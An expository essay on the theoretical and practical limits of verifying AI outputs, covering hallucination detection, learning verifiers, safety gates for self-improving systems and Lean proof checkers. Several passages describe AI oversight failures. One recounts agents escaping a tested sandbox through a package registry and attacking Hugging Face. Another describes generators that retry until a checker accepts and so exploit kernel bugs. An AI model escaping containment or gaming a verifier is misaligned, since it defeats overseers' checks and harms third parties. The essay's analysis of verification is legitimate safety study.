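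In one direction, a learner that identifies the true set is easily turned into a detector. At step *t*, the detector takes the learner's current guess and checks the first *t* statements in a fixed ordering of all statements. It outputs "hallucinates" if the model outputs any of these that lies outside the guessed set. The verdict stays right once the guess is right and the check has reached the model's first false statement, if there is one.

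The reverse direction turns a detector into a learner. True examples eventually rule out every candidate that omits part of the truth, but they never rule out one that contains the whole truth plus some falsehoods. The learner therefore runs a copy of the detector on each candidate, treating the candidate as a model's output, and the detector eventually flags any that cont ​ain falsehoods as hallucinating. At each step the learner names the first candidate on the list that fits the examples and has no flag, and from some point on this is always the true set.

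Dana Angluin showed in 1980 which lists allow identification. Each candidate must have a *tell-tale*, a finite set of its members that no smaller candidate inside it fully contains. In the example above, the set of all natural numbers has no tell-tale, because any finite set with largest number *n* is contained in the smaller candidate {1, ..., *n*}. Removing the set of all natural numbers from the list makes identification possible, because the largest number seen so far eventually identifies the true set.

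Karbasi and colleagues illustrate the game with a different list, the multiples of each whole number, and state that detection is impossible for it. This is a mistake because guessing the smallest number seen so far eventually gives the right answer. In Angluin's terms, *i* alone is a tell-tale for the multiples of *i*. The error doesn't affect their theorem.

The claim that detection from true examples is impossible for "most" collections is an informal judgment about how demanding Angluin's condition is, and it applies only to infinite collections. Every finite collection satisfies the condition, since each candidate needs at most one distinguishing member for each smaller candidate.

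Identification remains impossible even when no adversary controls the order of the examples. Kalavasis, Mehrotra and Velegkas (2024), in *On the Limits of Language Generation*, prove this for independent random draws from an unknown distribution over the true set. If a list fails Angluin's condition, no learner can bring its probability of naming the wrong set towards zero for every such distribution. In the example above, the distribution can make larger numbers so rare that a learner will probably settle on a finite set before seeing them. Karbasi and colleagues say that their own results extend to random examples by similar techniques.

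In this framework, it can be easier to produce true statements than to check them. Jon Kleinberg and Sendhil Mullainathan showed that for every list of infinite candidate sets, some generator eventually outputs only new, true statements. For instance, if every set in the example above also contained all the negative whole numbers, a generator could safely output new negative numbers forever without learning which positive numbers are true. The detector would still have the same problem with a model that outputs everything. Building on this theorem, Kalavasis and colleagues show that generators lose their advantage if they must also cover every true statement. For a broad class of generators, including models that produce text one piece at a time, doing this without error is impossible whenever identification is impossible.

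### What labelled errors change

In the second version of Karbasi and colleagues' game, the adversary goes through all statements, true and false, and labels each one correctly. Detection is then possible for every list of candidates. The detector outputs "does not hallucinate" until it receives a statement labeled "false" that the model can output, and "hallucinates" from then on.

If the model never hallucinates, this detector is always right. If the model does hallucinate, one of its false statements will eventually appear labeled "false", and every later verdict will be right. In the example with whole numbers, a single number labeled "false" shows that the true set is finite.

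The detector waits until someone points out a false statement and then checks whether the model can output it. It doesn't use the list of candidates, so it relies almost entirely on the labels. Karbasi and colleagues conclude that expert feedback is "fundamentally necessary". This is true for lists that fail Angluin's condition, provided that "expert" can mean any reliable source of labels, including a measuring instrument or a database.

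The theorem also does not closely match practical verification. It classifies the model's whole set of possible outputs, so a model that can produce one false statement is treated the same as one that can produce a million. Most language models give almost every string some tiny probability, so nearly all of them hallucinate under a literal reading of this definition. Karbasi and colleagues suggest studying whether the density of hallucinations exceeds a threshold, but they leave this open, along with how many labels a detector needs and what happens when some labels are wrong.

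### How many mistakes a learning verifier makes

*Verify to Amplify*, by Balcan and colleagues, proves bounds on the number of mistakes made by a verifier that has a finite list of candidate rules and hears an expert's verdict after every case. With 1,024 rules, the bound is 10 mistakes for a verifier that follows the majority, but it can rise to 1,023 for one that must never accept a wrong output.

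In the hard case, exactly one of 1,024 possible outputs is wrong, and each candidate rule rejects a different output. A perfectly sound verifier has to reject each new output, and each time the expert reveals that the output was correct, only one rule is eliminated. A verifier allowed one false acceptance can accept everything until the wrong output arrives, which identifies the right rule.

Balcan and colleagues also bound the total number of mistakes when the verifier may make up to *k* false acceptances. With *n* candidates, the total need never exceed the largest *m* for which the sum of the binomial coefficients C(*m*, 0) + C(*m*, 1) + ... + C(*m*, *k* + 1) is at most *n*. For 1,024 candidates this gives:

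| False acceptances allowed | Bound on total mistakes |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1,023 |
| 1 | 44 |
| 2 | 18 |
| 3 | 12 |
| 4 | 11 |
| 5 or more | 10 |

Most of the mistakes come from requiring that the verifier never accept a wrong solution. These are worst-case figures for any set of 1,024 rules, and some sets are much easier. Balcan and colleagues give the example of a river-crossing puzzle in which the verifier doesn't know which moves are legal. If ten moves are in doubt, there are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible rulebooks. The verifier can accept only solutions that use moves it has already confirmed. Each time it wrongly rejects a solution, it learns that another move is legal, so it makes at most ten mistakes and never accepts a wrong solution.

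All these bounds depend on an outside check by the expert. Even if the verifier makes only ten mistakes in a million cases, the expert must supply a million verdicts, including those that confirm the verifier's decisions. If the expert stops after a thousand cases, several candidates may fit all the verdicts so far but give different verdicts on the next case. Later theorems cover verifiers that query the expert on only some cases. The bounds also assume that one candidate is perfect, which a designer may have no way to confirm.

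A verifier can learn much less from correct examples alone than from labeled examples of both correct and wrong outputs. In *On Learning Verifiers*, Balcan and colleagues consider a verifier that must accept at least half of the correct outputs and no wrong ones. Suppose the possible outputs fall into 1,024 equal groups, and every output is correct except those in one unknown group. Correct examples never come from the wrong group, so after 256 of them, at least 768 groups remain unseen, and each is equally likely to be the wrong one. To accept half of the correct outputs, the verifier must accept some from at least 256 unseen groups, so it has at least a one-in-three chance of accepting wrong outputs. In general, the number of correct examples needed grows in proportion to the number of groups that could be the wrong one.

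The requirement drops to roughly the logarithm of the number of candidates when each problem has only a few correct solutions and the training data includes all of them. Any other solution must then be wrong, so the training data also identifies the incorrect ones.

An expert's verdicts may also cover the wrong cases. *Verify to Amplify* describes a generator that proposes a particular wrong step only after a verifier has mistakenly rejected a correct one. That wrong step never appears in records of the generator working with a perfect verifier, so a verifier trained on those records cannot learn about it. With *m* such records and a set of rules of complexity *d*, the verifier must either keep rejecting a fixed share of correct work or accept wrong work at a rate of at least order *d*/*m*. If the expert instead judges runs made with the learning verifier, the rate of false acceptances can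 fall to about 1/*m*, ignoring logarithmic factors.

### When the right verdict depends on the evaluator

In some cases the missing fact concerns what somebody wants. Majumdar (2026), in *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models*, proposes a measure of how much an AI system can learn about this from a request. Let *X* be the request and *Y* the output the user wants. The entropy *H*(*Y*) is the uncertainty about *Y*, in bits, before anyone reads the request. The mutual information *I*(*X*; *Y*) is the number of bits by which reading the request reduces it. Majumdar defines the *reliability ceiling* as

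*R*\* = *I*(*X*; *Y*) / *H*(*Y*).

Suppose customers want a list in one of four orders, all equally common, so that *H*(*Y*) is 2 bits. If each request narrows the choice to two orders, then *I*(*X*; *Y*) is 1 bit and *R*\* is 1/2. Processing the request can't add information about *Y* (the data processing inequality), so a larger model can't exceed the ceiling. A verifier that sees only the request and the output is under the same limit, because the generator made the output from the request and had no other knowledge of what the customer wanted.

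A low ceiling *R*\* means that no system can be right on every input, but a system may still be wrong only rarely. Suppose 99% of customers want their list sorted by date and the requests give no hint of who the others are. Then *I*(*X*; *Y*) and *R*\* are both zero, but a system that always sorts by date is right 99% of the time.

Majumdar splits the shortfall from 1 into two parts. The *resolvable gap* comes from information that exists but is missing from the request, such as a company's other code or a user's known preferences. The *subjective gap* comes from questions of taste that have no fixed answer. This gives three types of task:

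- *Fully verifiable* tasks have neither gap. Examples are arithmetic, formal proofs and programs with complete specifications.
- *Ideally verifiable* tasks have only a resolvable gap. Examples are factual questions, which a search may settle, and medical diagnosis, where further tests can help.
- *Unverifiable* tasks have a subjective gap. Examples are creative writing and open-ended advice.

Extra context can raise the ceiling on a verifier's accuracy by at most the size of the resolvable gap. For an ideally verifiable task, enough context raises the ceiling to 1. A verifier that can retrieve the missing document can distinguish the two worlds that looked identical without it.

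The boundary between the gaps depends on whose verdict counts. Whether a poem is good may have no single answer, but someone can ask a particular editor whether they will publish it and get one. If the system must satisfy that editor, a question that looked subjective becomes resolvable, with the editor as the outside check. If it must satisfy two editors who disagree about the same poem, any single verdict contradicts one of them. More information doesn't remove this conflict, because it arises within the actual world rather than between two possible ones, so the designer has to decide whose judgment to follow.

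Majumdar compares benchmark scores as evidence for different ceilings. On most writing benchmarks, the best models now have similar scores, well below full marks. On mathematics benchmarks where the best models have similar scores, those scores are nearly perfect. This fits the theory, but faulty reference answers or unreliable graders could also lower writing scores.

A verifier that checks work in progress also lacks information, because it sees only what the generator has written so far. Majumdar argues that this partial text is often enough for checking code, where many errors break local rules such as matching brackets, but not for poetry, where the worth of a word may depend on lines not yet written.

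### Facts that cost too much to check

Sometimes the missing fact can be found, but finding it takes more resources than the supervisor has. Mason and Anand model a supervisor with a fixed budget for each answer. If checking an answer fits within the budget, the supervisor learns whether it is true. Otherwise, the supervisor sees only the question and the answer. Suppose it would take two hours to establish whether Dr. Yamamoto's study exists, and the supervisor has five minutes. The supervisor must then judge the answer in the same way whether the study is real or invented. Unlike the earlier barriers, this one disappears if the supervisor is given the two hours.

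Mason and Anand go further and argue that a model trained by such a supervisor cannot learn to give the answer when the study is real and abstain when it isn't. An invented answer earns the same reward whether or not the study is real, so training doesn't teach the model to treat the two cases differently. The proof assumes that each training update depends only on what the supervisor sees and the reward that follows. In practice, the update also depends on the documents the model has read. A model could learn to answer only when a document supports the answer by training on questions that are easy to check, and then do the same on questions that are hard to check. The theorem does show that rewards on unchecked answers carry no information about which of them are true.

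Adding judges doesn't help if each sees only what the previous one passed on, since information can be lost along such a chain but not gained. Mason and Anand note that this doesn't apply if a later judge goes back to the original answer or receives new evidence, such as the documents the model retrieved.

Their experiments suggest that answers in practice are seldom as indistinguishable as the theorem assumes. They gave four small language models 200 questions, half with known answers and half designed to provoke invented ones. In separate tests, models reported more confidence in invented answers than in correct ones. Stated confidence had an AUC (the probability that a random correct answer scores higher than a random wrong one) of 0.28 to 0.36, worse than the 0.5 expected from guessing. A supervisor who knew this could reverse the scores and get 0.64 to 0.72. The text therefore carried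 some information about truth, at least for these models.

The model's uncertainty about each successive word or word fragment, which the text alone doesn't reveal, was a better signal, with an AUC of 0.757. Without any checking, 75.8% of responses were right, counting an abstention as right when a question had no answer. Mason and Anand then used different signals to choose which 30% of responses to check. Choosing by length raised accuracy to 87.6%, and choosing by the model's uncertainty raised it to 90.2%. Checking a random 30% would have given about 83%, assuming every check corrected any error it found.

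The uncertainty signal failed on citations because the models produced invented references more fluently than real ones. For those questions, Mason and Anand looked up whether the cited source existed, which raised accuracy to 91.8% with the same share of responses checked.

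## Whether rare errors are good enough on a long stream

Most people who rely on a verifier only need its errors to be rare enough to ignore, and the impossibility proofs don't rule that out. This is a good objection for a short run of ordinary cases, but it weakens as the stream gets longer and fails if an opponent chooses the cases.

### How errors can become negligible

The theorem by Suzuki and colleagues, that enough good training data can make a generator's errors as rare as desired, holds for any rule about which answers are acceptable, even a rule that no program can compute. It makes these assumptions:

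- The training inputs are independent draws from the same distribution as the later inputs.
- Every answer in the training data is acceptable.
- To know in advance how much data is enough, the developer needs a limit on how often long inputs occur. Without one, some amount of data is still enough, but nobody can say beforehand how much.

The proof uses a method that memorises the training examples in a table, looks up each new input and returns a blank if the input is missing. There are only finitely many short inputs, so with enough data the table covers nearly all the likely ones, and long inputs are too rare to matter. The table still fails on infinitely many inputs, as the worst-case theorems require.

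The method needs an impractical amount of data. Suppose inputs use 27 characters and 99.5% of them are at most 20 characters long. The bound in the proof then guarantees an error rate below 1% with 99% confidence after about 10³⁴ examples. Suzuki and colleagues don't recommend the method, and they expect the structure of real language to reduce the requirement. Without such structure, a no-free-lunch theorem applies. For any training method and any fixed amount of data, some rule and some distribution leave an expected error rate of at least 1/2. This is compatible with their positive theorem, in which the distribution is fixed first and the amount of data may depend on it.

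A verifier could also work from a table of expert verdicts on pairs of tasks and outputs. If it rejected every pair missing from the table, it would never accept a wrong output, however the cases in the stream arrived. But it would also reject every correct output that no expert had already judged. To be useful, it has to generalise to pairs outside the table, and then it can accept wrong outputs.

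Xu (2025), in *Hallucination is Inevitable for LLMs with the Open World Assumption*, objects that future inputs need not resemble past ones. Xu uses Bertrand Russell's example of a turkey that expects to be fed each morning because it always has been, until the farmer slaughters it. Xu argues that training a second model to detect errors doesn't help, because the detector also has to generalise to new cases. Suzuki and colleagues explicitly exclude changes in the distribution from their theorem, so they and Xu agree on what it covers. Xu's claim that errors are inevitable goes too far, since a learner without a guarantee may still happen to be right. The point about detectors also doesn't apply to a verifier that recomputes the answer, for example by multiplying the factors of a number.

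### What a small error rate adds up to

Suppose a verifier is wrong on each case with probability 1 in 10,000, independently of the others. The chance that it gets 10,000 cases right is 0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, or about 37%, so the chance of at least one error is about 63%. After 50,000 cases, the chance of at least one error is over 99%. Keeping that chance to 1% over 10,000 cases would take an error rate of about 1 in a million.

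These figures change if errors have a common cause. Suppose there is a 1 in 10,000 chance that the verifier has a flaw that makes every verdict wrong. The expected number of errors in 10,000 cases is still one, but the verifier will almost certainly make no errors, and there is a tiny chance that it will make 10,000.

Errors also build up quickly when a system repeatedly modifies itself based on little evidence. In *Statistical Gödel Machines*, Wu, Yin and colleagues (2025) simulated a program that adjusted its own settings for numerical integration over 40 rounds. One version adopted any change that looked better on eight sampled tasks. In 76.5% of 2,000 runs, it adopted at least one change that was no improvement.

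On an endless stream, any constant rate of independent errors eventually produces an error. The verifier has a chance of never erring only if its error probabilities shrink fast enough for their sum to stay finite. If they add up to 0.05, the chance of ever making an error is at most 5%, whether or not the errors are independent. Wu and colleagues give a schedule that keeps the sum within 0.05 by limiting the error probability on the *k*th test to 0.05/[*k*(*k* + 1)]. That allows 2.5% on the first test, 0.83% on the second and about 0.05% on the tenth.

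A finite sum also means that, with probability 1, the verifier makes only finitely many errors, so it is right from some point on. For some questions, no method can guarantee this, however many samples it sees. *Prediction with eventual almost sure guarantees* (2020) gives the example of deciding whether an unknown distribution over the whole numbers has an entropy of at least 100.

### Gates for self-improving systems

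Scrivens (2026), in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Safety Verification for Self-Improving Systems*, asks how much useful work a verifier must give up to keep its total risk bounded. Here the outputs are changes that an AI system proposes to its own parameters, and the verifier is a gate that accepts or rejects each one. At each step, it accepts some share of unsafe changes and some share of safe ones. Scrivens wants the unsafe shares to have a finite sum over an endless stream, and the safe shares to have an infinite sum so that the system never stops improving.

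Scrivens calls a gate a *classifier* if it judges each change by features on which safe and unsafe changes overlap. In the main example, the gate scores every change. Scores of unsafe changes follow a bell curve centred on 0 with a standard deviation of 1, and scores of safe changes follow the same curve centred on 1. The total risk allowed over a million steps is 1, and it is best to divide it evenly, accepting one unsafe change in a million at every step. That requires a cut-off of 4.75. Even if all million proposals were safe, only about 87 would score high enough to be accepted. A sound verifier that accepts half of the safe changes would accept 500,000.

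A total risk of 1 is not very strict, because if all million proposals were unsafe, the gate would have a 63% chance of accepting at least one.

Scrivens's sound verifier starts from parameters that have passed a full safety test by a margin *m*. If moving the parameters by a distance *d* can change the system's behaviour by at most *Ld*, then every change shorter than *m*/*L* is safe, and the verifier accepts exactly those changes. The test covers a fixed list of situations, so the safety guarantee applies only to those situations.

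### How much depends on the example

The gap between 87 and 500,000 depends heavily on how well the classifier's scores separate safe changes from unsafe ones. If the two sets of scores follow bell curves whose centres are Δ standard deviations apart, Scrivens's ceiling for *N* steps and total risk *B* is *N* × Φ(Φ⁻¹(*B*/*N*) + Δ), where Φ(*x*) is the share of a standard bell curve below *x*. The figures below are for a million steps and a total risk of 1. AUC is again the probability that a random safe change scores higher than a random unsafe one.

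| Separation (Δ) | AUC | Most safe changes accepted, per million |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.760 | 87 |
| 2 | 0.921 | about 2,900 |
| 3 | 0.983 | about 40,000 |
| 4 | 0.998 | about 226,000 |
| 5 | 0.9998 | about 597,000 |

A classifier with a separation of 5 could beat the sound verifier's 500,000, but it would be hard in practice to confirm that its scores follow a bell curve so far into the tail. In the companion paper, *Empirical Validation of the Classification–Verification Dichotomy for AI Safety Gates* (2026), Scrivens measured separations of only 0.059 to 0.091 on three simulated robots, barely better than guessing.

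The ceiling also depends on the shape of the overlap. Suppose a gate that accepts a share δ of unsafe changes can accept √δ of the safe ones. The ceiling then grows with the square root of the number of steps, reaching 1,000 at a million steps. Scrivens describes much slower growth as universal but derives it only for bell curves.

For endless streams, Scrivens proves that a classifier accepts only finitely many improvements if its false-acceptance rate falls at least as fast as 1/*n*ᵖ for some *p* above 1, provided safe and unsafe changes overlap enough. The theorem doesn't cover slower schedules such as 1/(*n* ln² *n*), which also have a finite sum. With these, a classifier can sometimes keep its total risk bounded and still accept improvements forever. Scrivens treats them as edge cases, but *Self-Evolving Agents with Anytime-Valid Certificates* (Sengupta, 2026) uses one for agents that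 edit their own prompts and tools. Scrivens also excludes cases where safe and unsafe changes don't overlap, where parameters take only discrete values, or where the system is confined to changes already known to be safe.

The most important assumption is that the classifier gets no more evidence about the millionth change than about the first. Wu and colleagues' gate can instead run more tests as its error allowance shrinks. Suppose it should accept at least 90% of changes that raise the average score by five percentage points. By their formula, about 9,500 paired test results are enough for the first change and about 40,000 for the millionth. The number grows slowly because it depends on the logarithm of the allowed error. A statistical gate can therefore keep accepting a constant share of worthwhile changes with bounded total risk, as long as someone keeps supplying fresh test tasks and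 a reliable way to score them.

The comparison also favors the sound verifier because it uses all the parameters, while the classifier uses only a summary. If the classifier could use the distance from the tested parameters as a feature, it could apply the same rule and accept the same changes. The theorem would then no longer apply to it, since no unsafe change lies within the safe distance. The difference between the two gates therefore comes from the information they use, as in the proofs about missing information.

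The verifier's high acceptance rate also depends on the changes being very small. For a controller with 240 parameters, Scrivens reports about 50% acceptance when each parameter typically moves by 0.00033. If each parameter typically moved by 0.01, as in the changes the classifiers had to judge, the verifier would accept fewer than one in a million.

To go further, the system must stop, run the full safety test again and start from a new point. Scrivens tried this while fine-tuning Qwen2.5-7B, a language model with 7.6 billion parameters. The distance rule accepted 151 of 200 steps. The other 49 went to a test with 50 adversarial prompts, which rejected 20 of those steps, and the final model narrowly failed the test. Scrivens could only estimate *L* for a model of this size, so the rule's soundness depended on the estimate. In a separate robot experiment that also used estimates, one of five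 runs had six false acceptances in 400 checks.

### Limiting the share of mistakes

A less demanding goal is to limit the share of accepted changes that are bad. *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement with Statistical Guarantees* (Gao, Qi and Cui, 2026) describes a gate called TRUST that does this for AI agents that revise their own prompts, memory and workflows. Its error allowance grows with the number of changes it has accepted, because one bad change among twenty is a smaller share than one among two.

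Gao and colleagues tested several gates on three sets of tasks with two language models, running each combination five times for 30 rounds. A greedy gate accepted any change that improved the validation score. Two other gates used Wu and colleagues' approach to limit the chance of ever accepting a bad change. Across all runs, one of these two accepted no changes and the other accepted three. On average, 45.59% of the changes the greedy gate accepted did not improve performance on held-out questions, compared with 2.78% for the TRUST gate.

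The strict gates had too little evidence. By one of Wu and colleagues' formulas, a change needs an observed gain of about 19 percentage points to pass a test at the 2.5% level with 200 examples, the size of the whole validation set. TRUST's formal guarantee was much looser than its results. It allowed an expected 30% of accepted changes to lower the average score by 10 points or more.

Averaged over the six settings, the final gain was 24.8 percentage points for TRUST and 23.6 for the greedy gate, which had the larger gain in two settings. The greedy gate's many bad changes reduced its final gain only slightly because later improvements made up for them.

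### When an average guarantee is enough

A guarantee on the average error rate is enough when each error does little harm and people can undo it. In that case only the total cost matters, and it grows in proportion to the number of errors. If each wrong answer costs $50 to correct, an error rate of 1 in 10,000 costs half a cent per answer, far less than paying an expert to check every answer. The operator still needs some way to notice if the error rate rises.

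If a single error could do irreversible harm, the chance of at least one error matters more than the average rate. At the same error rate, that chance is 63% over 10,000 cases. It isn't always obvious which errors are reversible. Sengupta treats every accepted edit as irreversible. Wu and colleagues point out that a developer can often restore an earlier version of a model, but can't recover the resources already spent or the opportunities missed.

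A low average error rate on ordinary inputs also doesn't protect against an opponent who chooses the inputs. If a verifier accepts one wrong output in 10,000, an opponent who can try 10,000 different wrong outputs at random has a 63% chance of finding one that it accepts. If the verifier always gives the same verdict on the same output, the opponent can then submit that output repeatedly, and every acceptance will be an error. Some guarantees limit the average error on an arbitrary stream, but they depend on escalating some cases. A sound verifier needs no such limit on false acceptances because it never accepts a wrong output.

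## Proof checkers, tests and real-world outcomes as outside checks

A proof checker is the clearest example of a fully automatic verifier that can be right on every input. It takes a statement and a proposed proof, both in a formal language, and checks whether each step follows from fixed rules. Rice's theorem doesn't apply because this is a question about the text. The checker also has all the information it needs, because the verdict depends only on the statement, the proof and the rules, regardless of the order in which proofs arrive or where they come from.

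### How a proof checker works

Lean, a widely used proof assistant, checks every proof with a small program called the *kernel*. Lean treats a statement as a type, in the programmer's sense, and a proof as an expression of that type. For example, a proof of "if a number is divisible by 4, it is even" is a function. Given a proof that 12 is divisible by 4, the function returns a proof that 12 is even. If someone instead applies the function to a proof that 12 is divisible by 3, the kernel rejects the expression because the types don't match. A long proof is a large expression built from such pieces, and the kernel checks them all.

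An ideal kernel's result doesn't depend on the generator's honesty. *Safety Is Π₁, Provability Is Σ₁* (Kang and Kim, 2026) describes a "statistical proposer" that supplies candidate proofs and a "deductive verifier" that accepts or rejects each one within a number of steps bounded in advance. How the proposer found the candidate doesn't affect the result.

Lean's kernel often has to check whether two expressions are equal by definition. The release notes in the Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.34.0* (2026) describe its test for this as sound but incomplete, so the kernel can reject a valid proof. The writer can usually get such a proof accepted by spelling out more steps.

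Checking a proof is much easier than deciding whether one exists. Kang and Kim prove that any automatic search with a computable limit on the number of attempts will stop before finding a proof for infinitely many provable statements, however good the proposer is. This does little harm in mathematics, because nobody takes a failed search as evidence that no proof exists.

### What checkers settled in 2026

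In August 2026, AI agents at Anthropic wrote a Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which Andrew Wiles first proved in the 1990s. According to Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem*, the work took a little under two weeks. The proof contains 29,511 theorems in about 13 million lines, and Anthropic checked it with Lean and two external checkers.

To trust the theorem, someone has to read its statement, which is short, but nobody has to read the 13 million lines. A tool called comparator confirmed that the statement matches the one in Mathlib, a shared library of formal mathematics. The proof's overall approach also came from people, since it follows the published argument of Wiles and Richard Taylor.

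OpenAI's October 2026 release of mathematics included many results that no proof checker had verified. The release contained 719 AI-generated manuscripts. *Trust, but verify, audit and attribute* (Eigner, Süli and Hollós, 2026) reports that about 42% of the top-line results had Lean formalisations. OpenAI warned that some of the results without formalisations could have issues. Kang and Kim add that the catalogue of formalisations listed its own review status as unchecked.

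Some results can be checked without a proof assistant. The Jacobian conjecture, from 1939, says that a certain kind of polynomial map can always be reversed by another polynomial map. In July 2026, Alpöge and Anthropic's model Fable 5 refuted it with a single map. The message containing the map was 216 characters long, according to The Next Web's *An AI just broke an 87-year-old maths problem*. *Where Polanyi Meets Galois* (Chuma, Otsuka and colleagues, 2026) points out that a brief calculation is enough to verify the map. The calculation doesn't explain why such a map exists. The mathematician Terence Tao said the construction looked like a "massive miracle" and wrote a "digestion" of it for other mathematicians.

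Experts already rely on proof checkers' verdicts. In *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition*, Yuen discusses an AI proof of a theorem in quantum information. Yuen had proved a weaker version in 2016 and presumed that the new proof was correct, citing a reported formalisation in Lean.

### Bugs in the checker

A kernel is a program and can have bugs. On July 25, 2026, Ramana Kumar published a false Lean disproof of the Collatz conjecture in number theory. Machine Logic's *Why is it all in the kernel?* reports that the disproof passed both Lean's kernel and an independent checker, nanoda. According to the Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.2* (2026), nanoda didn't have the kernel's bug, but Kumar had also exploited an unrelated one in nanoda.

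skybrian, in *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*, quotes Lean's developers as saying that they pushed a fix one hour after the bug report. Anyone who reviewed the disproof, including Anthropic's model Claude, could see that it was cheating, according to *Can you hear the shape of a Lean soundness bug?*. The same post predicts that a false proof will survive both AI and human review within a year.

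In September, Lean's developers fixed three more bugs that allowed a proof of "False", a statement from which every other statement follows. OpenAI's internal models had found all three. Nanoda, a separate checker, caught two exploits based on one of these bugs but accepted a bogus proof based on another, so in that case both checkers failed. Triggering any of the bugs required deliberately constructed input.

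Cook, in *Automation and Validation*, considers such failures very unlikely, because a wrong proof would have to exploit an unknown error in the checker by chance. This argument is good when the proofs come from people trying to prove something true, but weaker when they come from a model that keeps trying until the checker accepts, because that process selects for anything that passes, including an exploit. How far we can trust a proof accepted by a real kernel therefore depends somewhat on the generator's honesty, though it wouldn't if the kernel were ideal.

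Users can also end up trusting more than the kernel. Trail of Bits' *A "proof" of Fermat's Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) describes a very short "proof" that Lean 4.33.1 marked as correct. The error arose outside the kernel. The proof used an option that relies on Lean's compiler to calculate a result, and for one operation on text the compiled code did not match the operation's definition. Lean can list the axioms behind a theorem, and the list for this one included the extra assumption about the compiler.

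Kang and Kim suggest reducing the risk from kernel bugs by checking proofs again with an independent verifier, proving the kernel correct in another theory, or keeping the kernel small enough for people to inspect.

### Proving the wrong statement

Cook thinks people are far more likely to prove the wrong thing than to be misled by a faulty checker. Eigner and colleagues distinguish the *claim* an author makes, the *artefact* a tool runs (such as a formal statement or a script) and the tool's *verdict*. A good checker gives the right verdict on the artefact but can't check whether the artefact expresses the claim.

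Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, show how a definition can change meaning unnoticed when it is translated into Lean. Suppose a textbook defines a number as the smallest *n* for which *x* + *y* = *n* has no solution in the natural numbers, counting 0. There is always a solution, *x* = *n* and *y* = 0, so the textbook's number doesn't exist. But Lean's function for finding the smallest member of a set of natural numbers returns 0 when the set is empty. A translation that uses this function therefore defines the number as 0, and Lean will accept theorems about it.

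They also prove that no algorithm can tell, for every definition of this general kind, whether the number exists, even if the algorithm is given the answer to every halting problem. They conclude that faithful translation is "harder than any computational problem". This conclusion depends on requiring the translator to refuse whenever the number doesn't exist. A translator could instead make the number's existence a separate claim. Lean would then accept a theorem about the number only if someone had proved that claim or the theorem stated it as an assumption.

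Mistranslation is also a practical problem. In spring 2026, Meta announced that it had translated 26 textbooks into Lean, producing 45,000 verified declarations. Other AI systems did most of the checking that the translations preserved the original meaning. Bastounis and colleagues quote several Lean users who examined the results. One looked at a book in which Meta reported formalising 56% of the target statements, and couldn't find any formalised statement without a fatal error.

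Even when a Lean proof establishes the right theorem, it may not support the written proof published with it. OpenAI released a paper and a Lean proof showing that solutions to the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow can blow up in finite time. At one step, the paper bounds *m* derivatives of one function using *m* + 4 derivatives of another, while the corresponding Lean theorem needs *m* + 5. Bastounis and colleagues found that another step differs in both its bound and its argument. The Lean proof therefore establishes the theorem but not every step in the paper. Bastounis and colleagues don't say whether the paper contains an error.

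They also gave ChatGPT a wrong proof of a true statement about a cubic polynomial and asked for a Lean version. It fixed the mistake and returned a correct proof. That is enough for a user who only wants to know whether the statement is true, but it would mislead a student who wanted their own proof checked.

### Passing tests

Most software has no complete formal specification, so developers rely on tests. Each test shows what a program does on one input. A single failure proves that the program is faulty, but passing a finite number of tests can't prove it correct for an unlimited set of inputs. Eigner and colleagues cite a study that made the tests in a standard coding benchmark more thorough, after which a substantial share of the AI-written solutions that had counted as correct failed.

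A system can pass its tests and still be unsafe. In July 2026, OpenAI was running AI agents on hacking tasks in a sandbox, an isolated environment it had tested and validated. As Kang and Kim recount, the agents combined several previously unknown vulnerabilities and escaped through a package registry, a service for downloading software. About 700 of the agents then attacked the company Hugging Face.

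A proof can cover every input to a program, even if the program is never run on most of them. The usual method is to find an *invariant*, a property that is true at the start, that every step preserves and that rules out the failure in question. For example, a counter that starts at 0 and adds 2 at each step is always even, so it never reaches 7.

Such a proof is about a model of the system, which may differ from the system itself. In Kang and Kim's account, the sandbox tests treated the registry as a channel for fetching packages, but agents could also use the real registry to send requests to other servers. A safety proof for that model would have been valid, but the agents would still have escaped. Cook gives a similar example from drone software, a collision-avoidance system whose proof covered only objects flying at precisely constant velocity and precisely the same altitude.

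### Levels of autonomy

*Grading the Graders* (Yin, 2026) ranks verifiers by where their standard of correctness comes from and what they guarantee about the outputs they accept. Yin uses "completeness" to mean that an output leaves out no correct answer, which differs from a verifier's completeness.

| Level | Source of the standard | What acceptance guarantees |
|---|---|---|
| L0 | The language model's own declaration | Nothing |
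| L1 | Fixed rules taken from the problem or code | The output matches the rules |
| L2 | Independent evidence, such as a known answer or a measurement | The proposed answers are correct |
| L3 | One property expressed in a decidable system | No answer is missing, for that property |
| L4 | A proof system for a whole domain | No answer is missing within the domain |
| L5 | A universal standard | No answer is missing for any property (impossible) |

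In one of Yin's tests, a problem had the solutions 0 and 2, but the AI system proposed only 2. A verifier at L2 substituted 2 into the problem, found that it worked and accepted the answer. A verifier at L3 solves the equation itself and compares the full set of solutions, so it detects that 0 is missing.

To claim L3 or L4, a designer must state the domain in advance, in a form a program can check. One of Yin's examples is polynomial equations with real coefficients and degree at most 4. The designer can extend the guarantee by enlarging the domain, but not by testing more candidates.

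Yin's argument against L5 combines three limits. Rice's theorem rules out a universal verifier for program behaviour, the truth of claims about the world isn't a formal question, and matters of taste may have no true answer. Only the first is a theorem, while the other two concern what kinds of question can have a formal answer.

The levels apply to particular claims, so a single system can make claims at several levels. If a language model writes a theorem and Lean checks the proof, the claim "this statement is proved" is at L4, but "this is the right statement" is at L0. Yin's own mathematics system had this problem. Its checker passed all 42 unit tests, but a language model chose which subproblems to give it and sometimes chose the wrong ones. The full system solved 16, 15 and 13 of 20 problems in three runs, while the language model alone solved all 20 each time.

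Assigning a level also takes judgment. The kappa for agreement between Yin and AI raters was only about 0.43 to 0.55, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

### Claims about the world

A derivation alone can't settle a claim about the world. A program can check that a forecast of a 70% chance of rain follows from a set of records and assumptions, but it can't prove mathematically that the records are accurate or the assumptions true. Kang and Kim make this point about probabilities, whose true values depend on the world and not on mathematical definitions.

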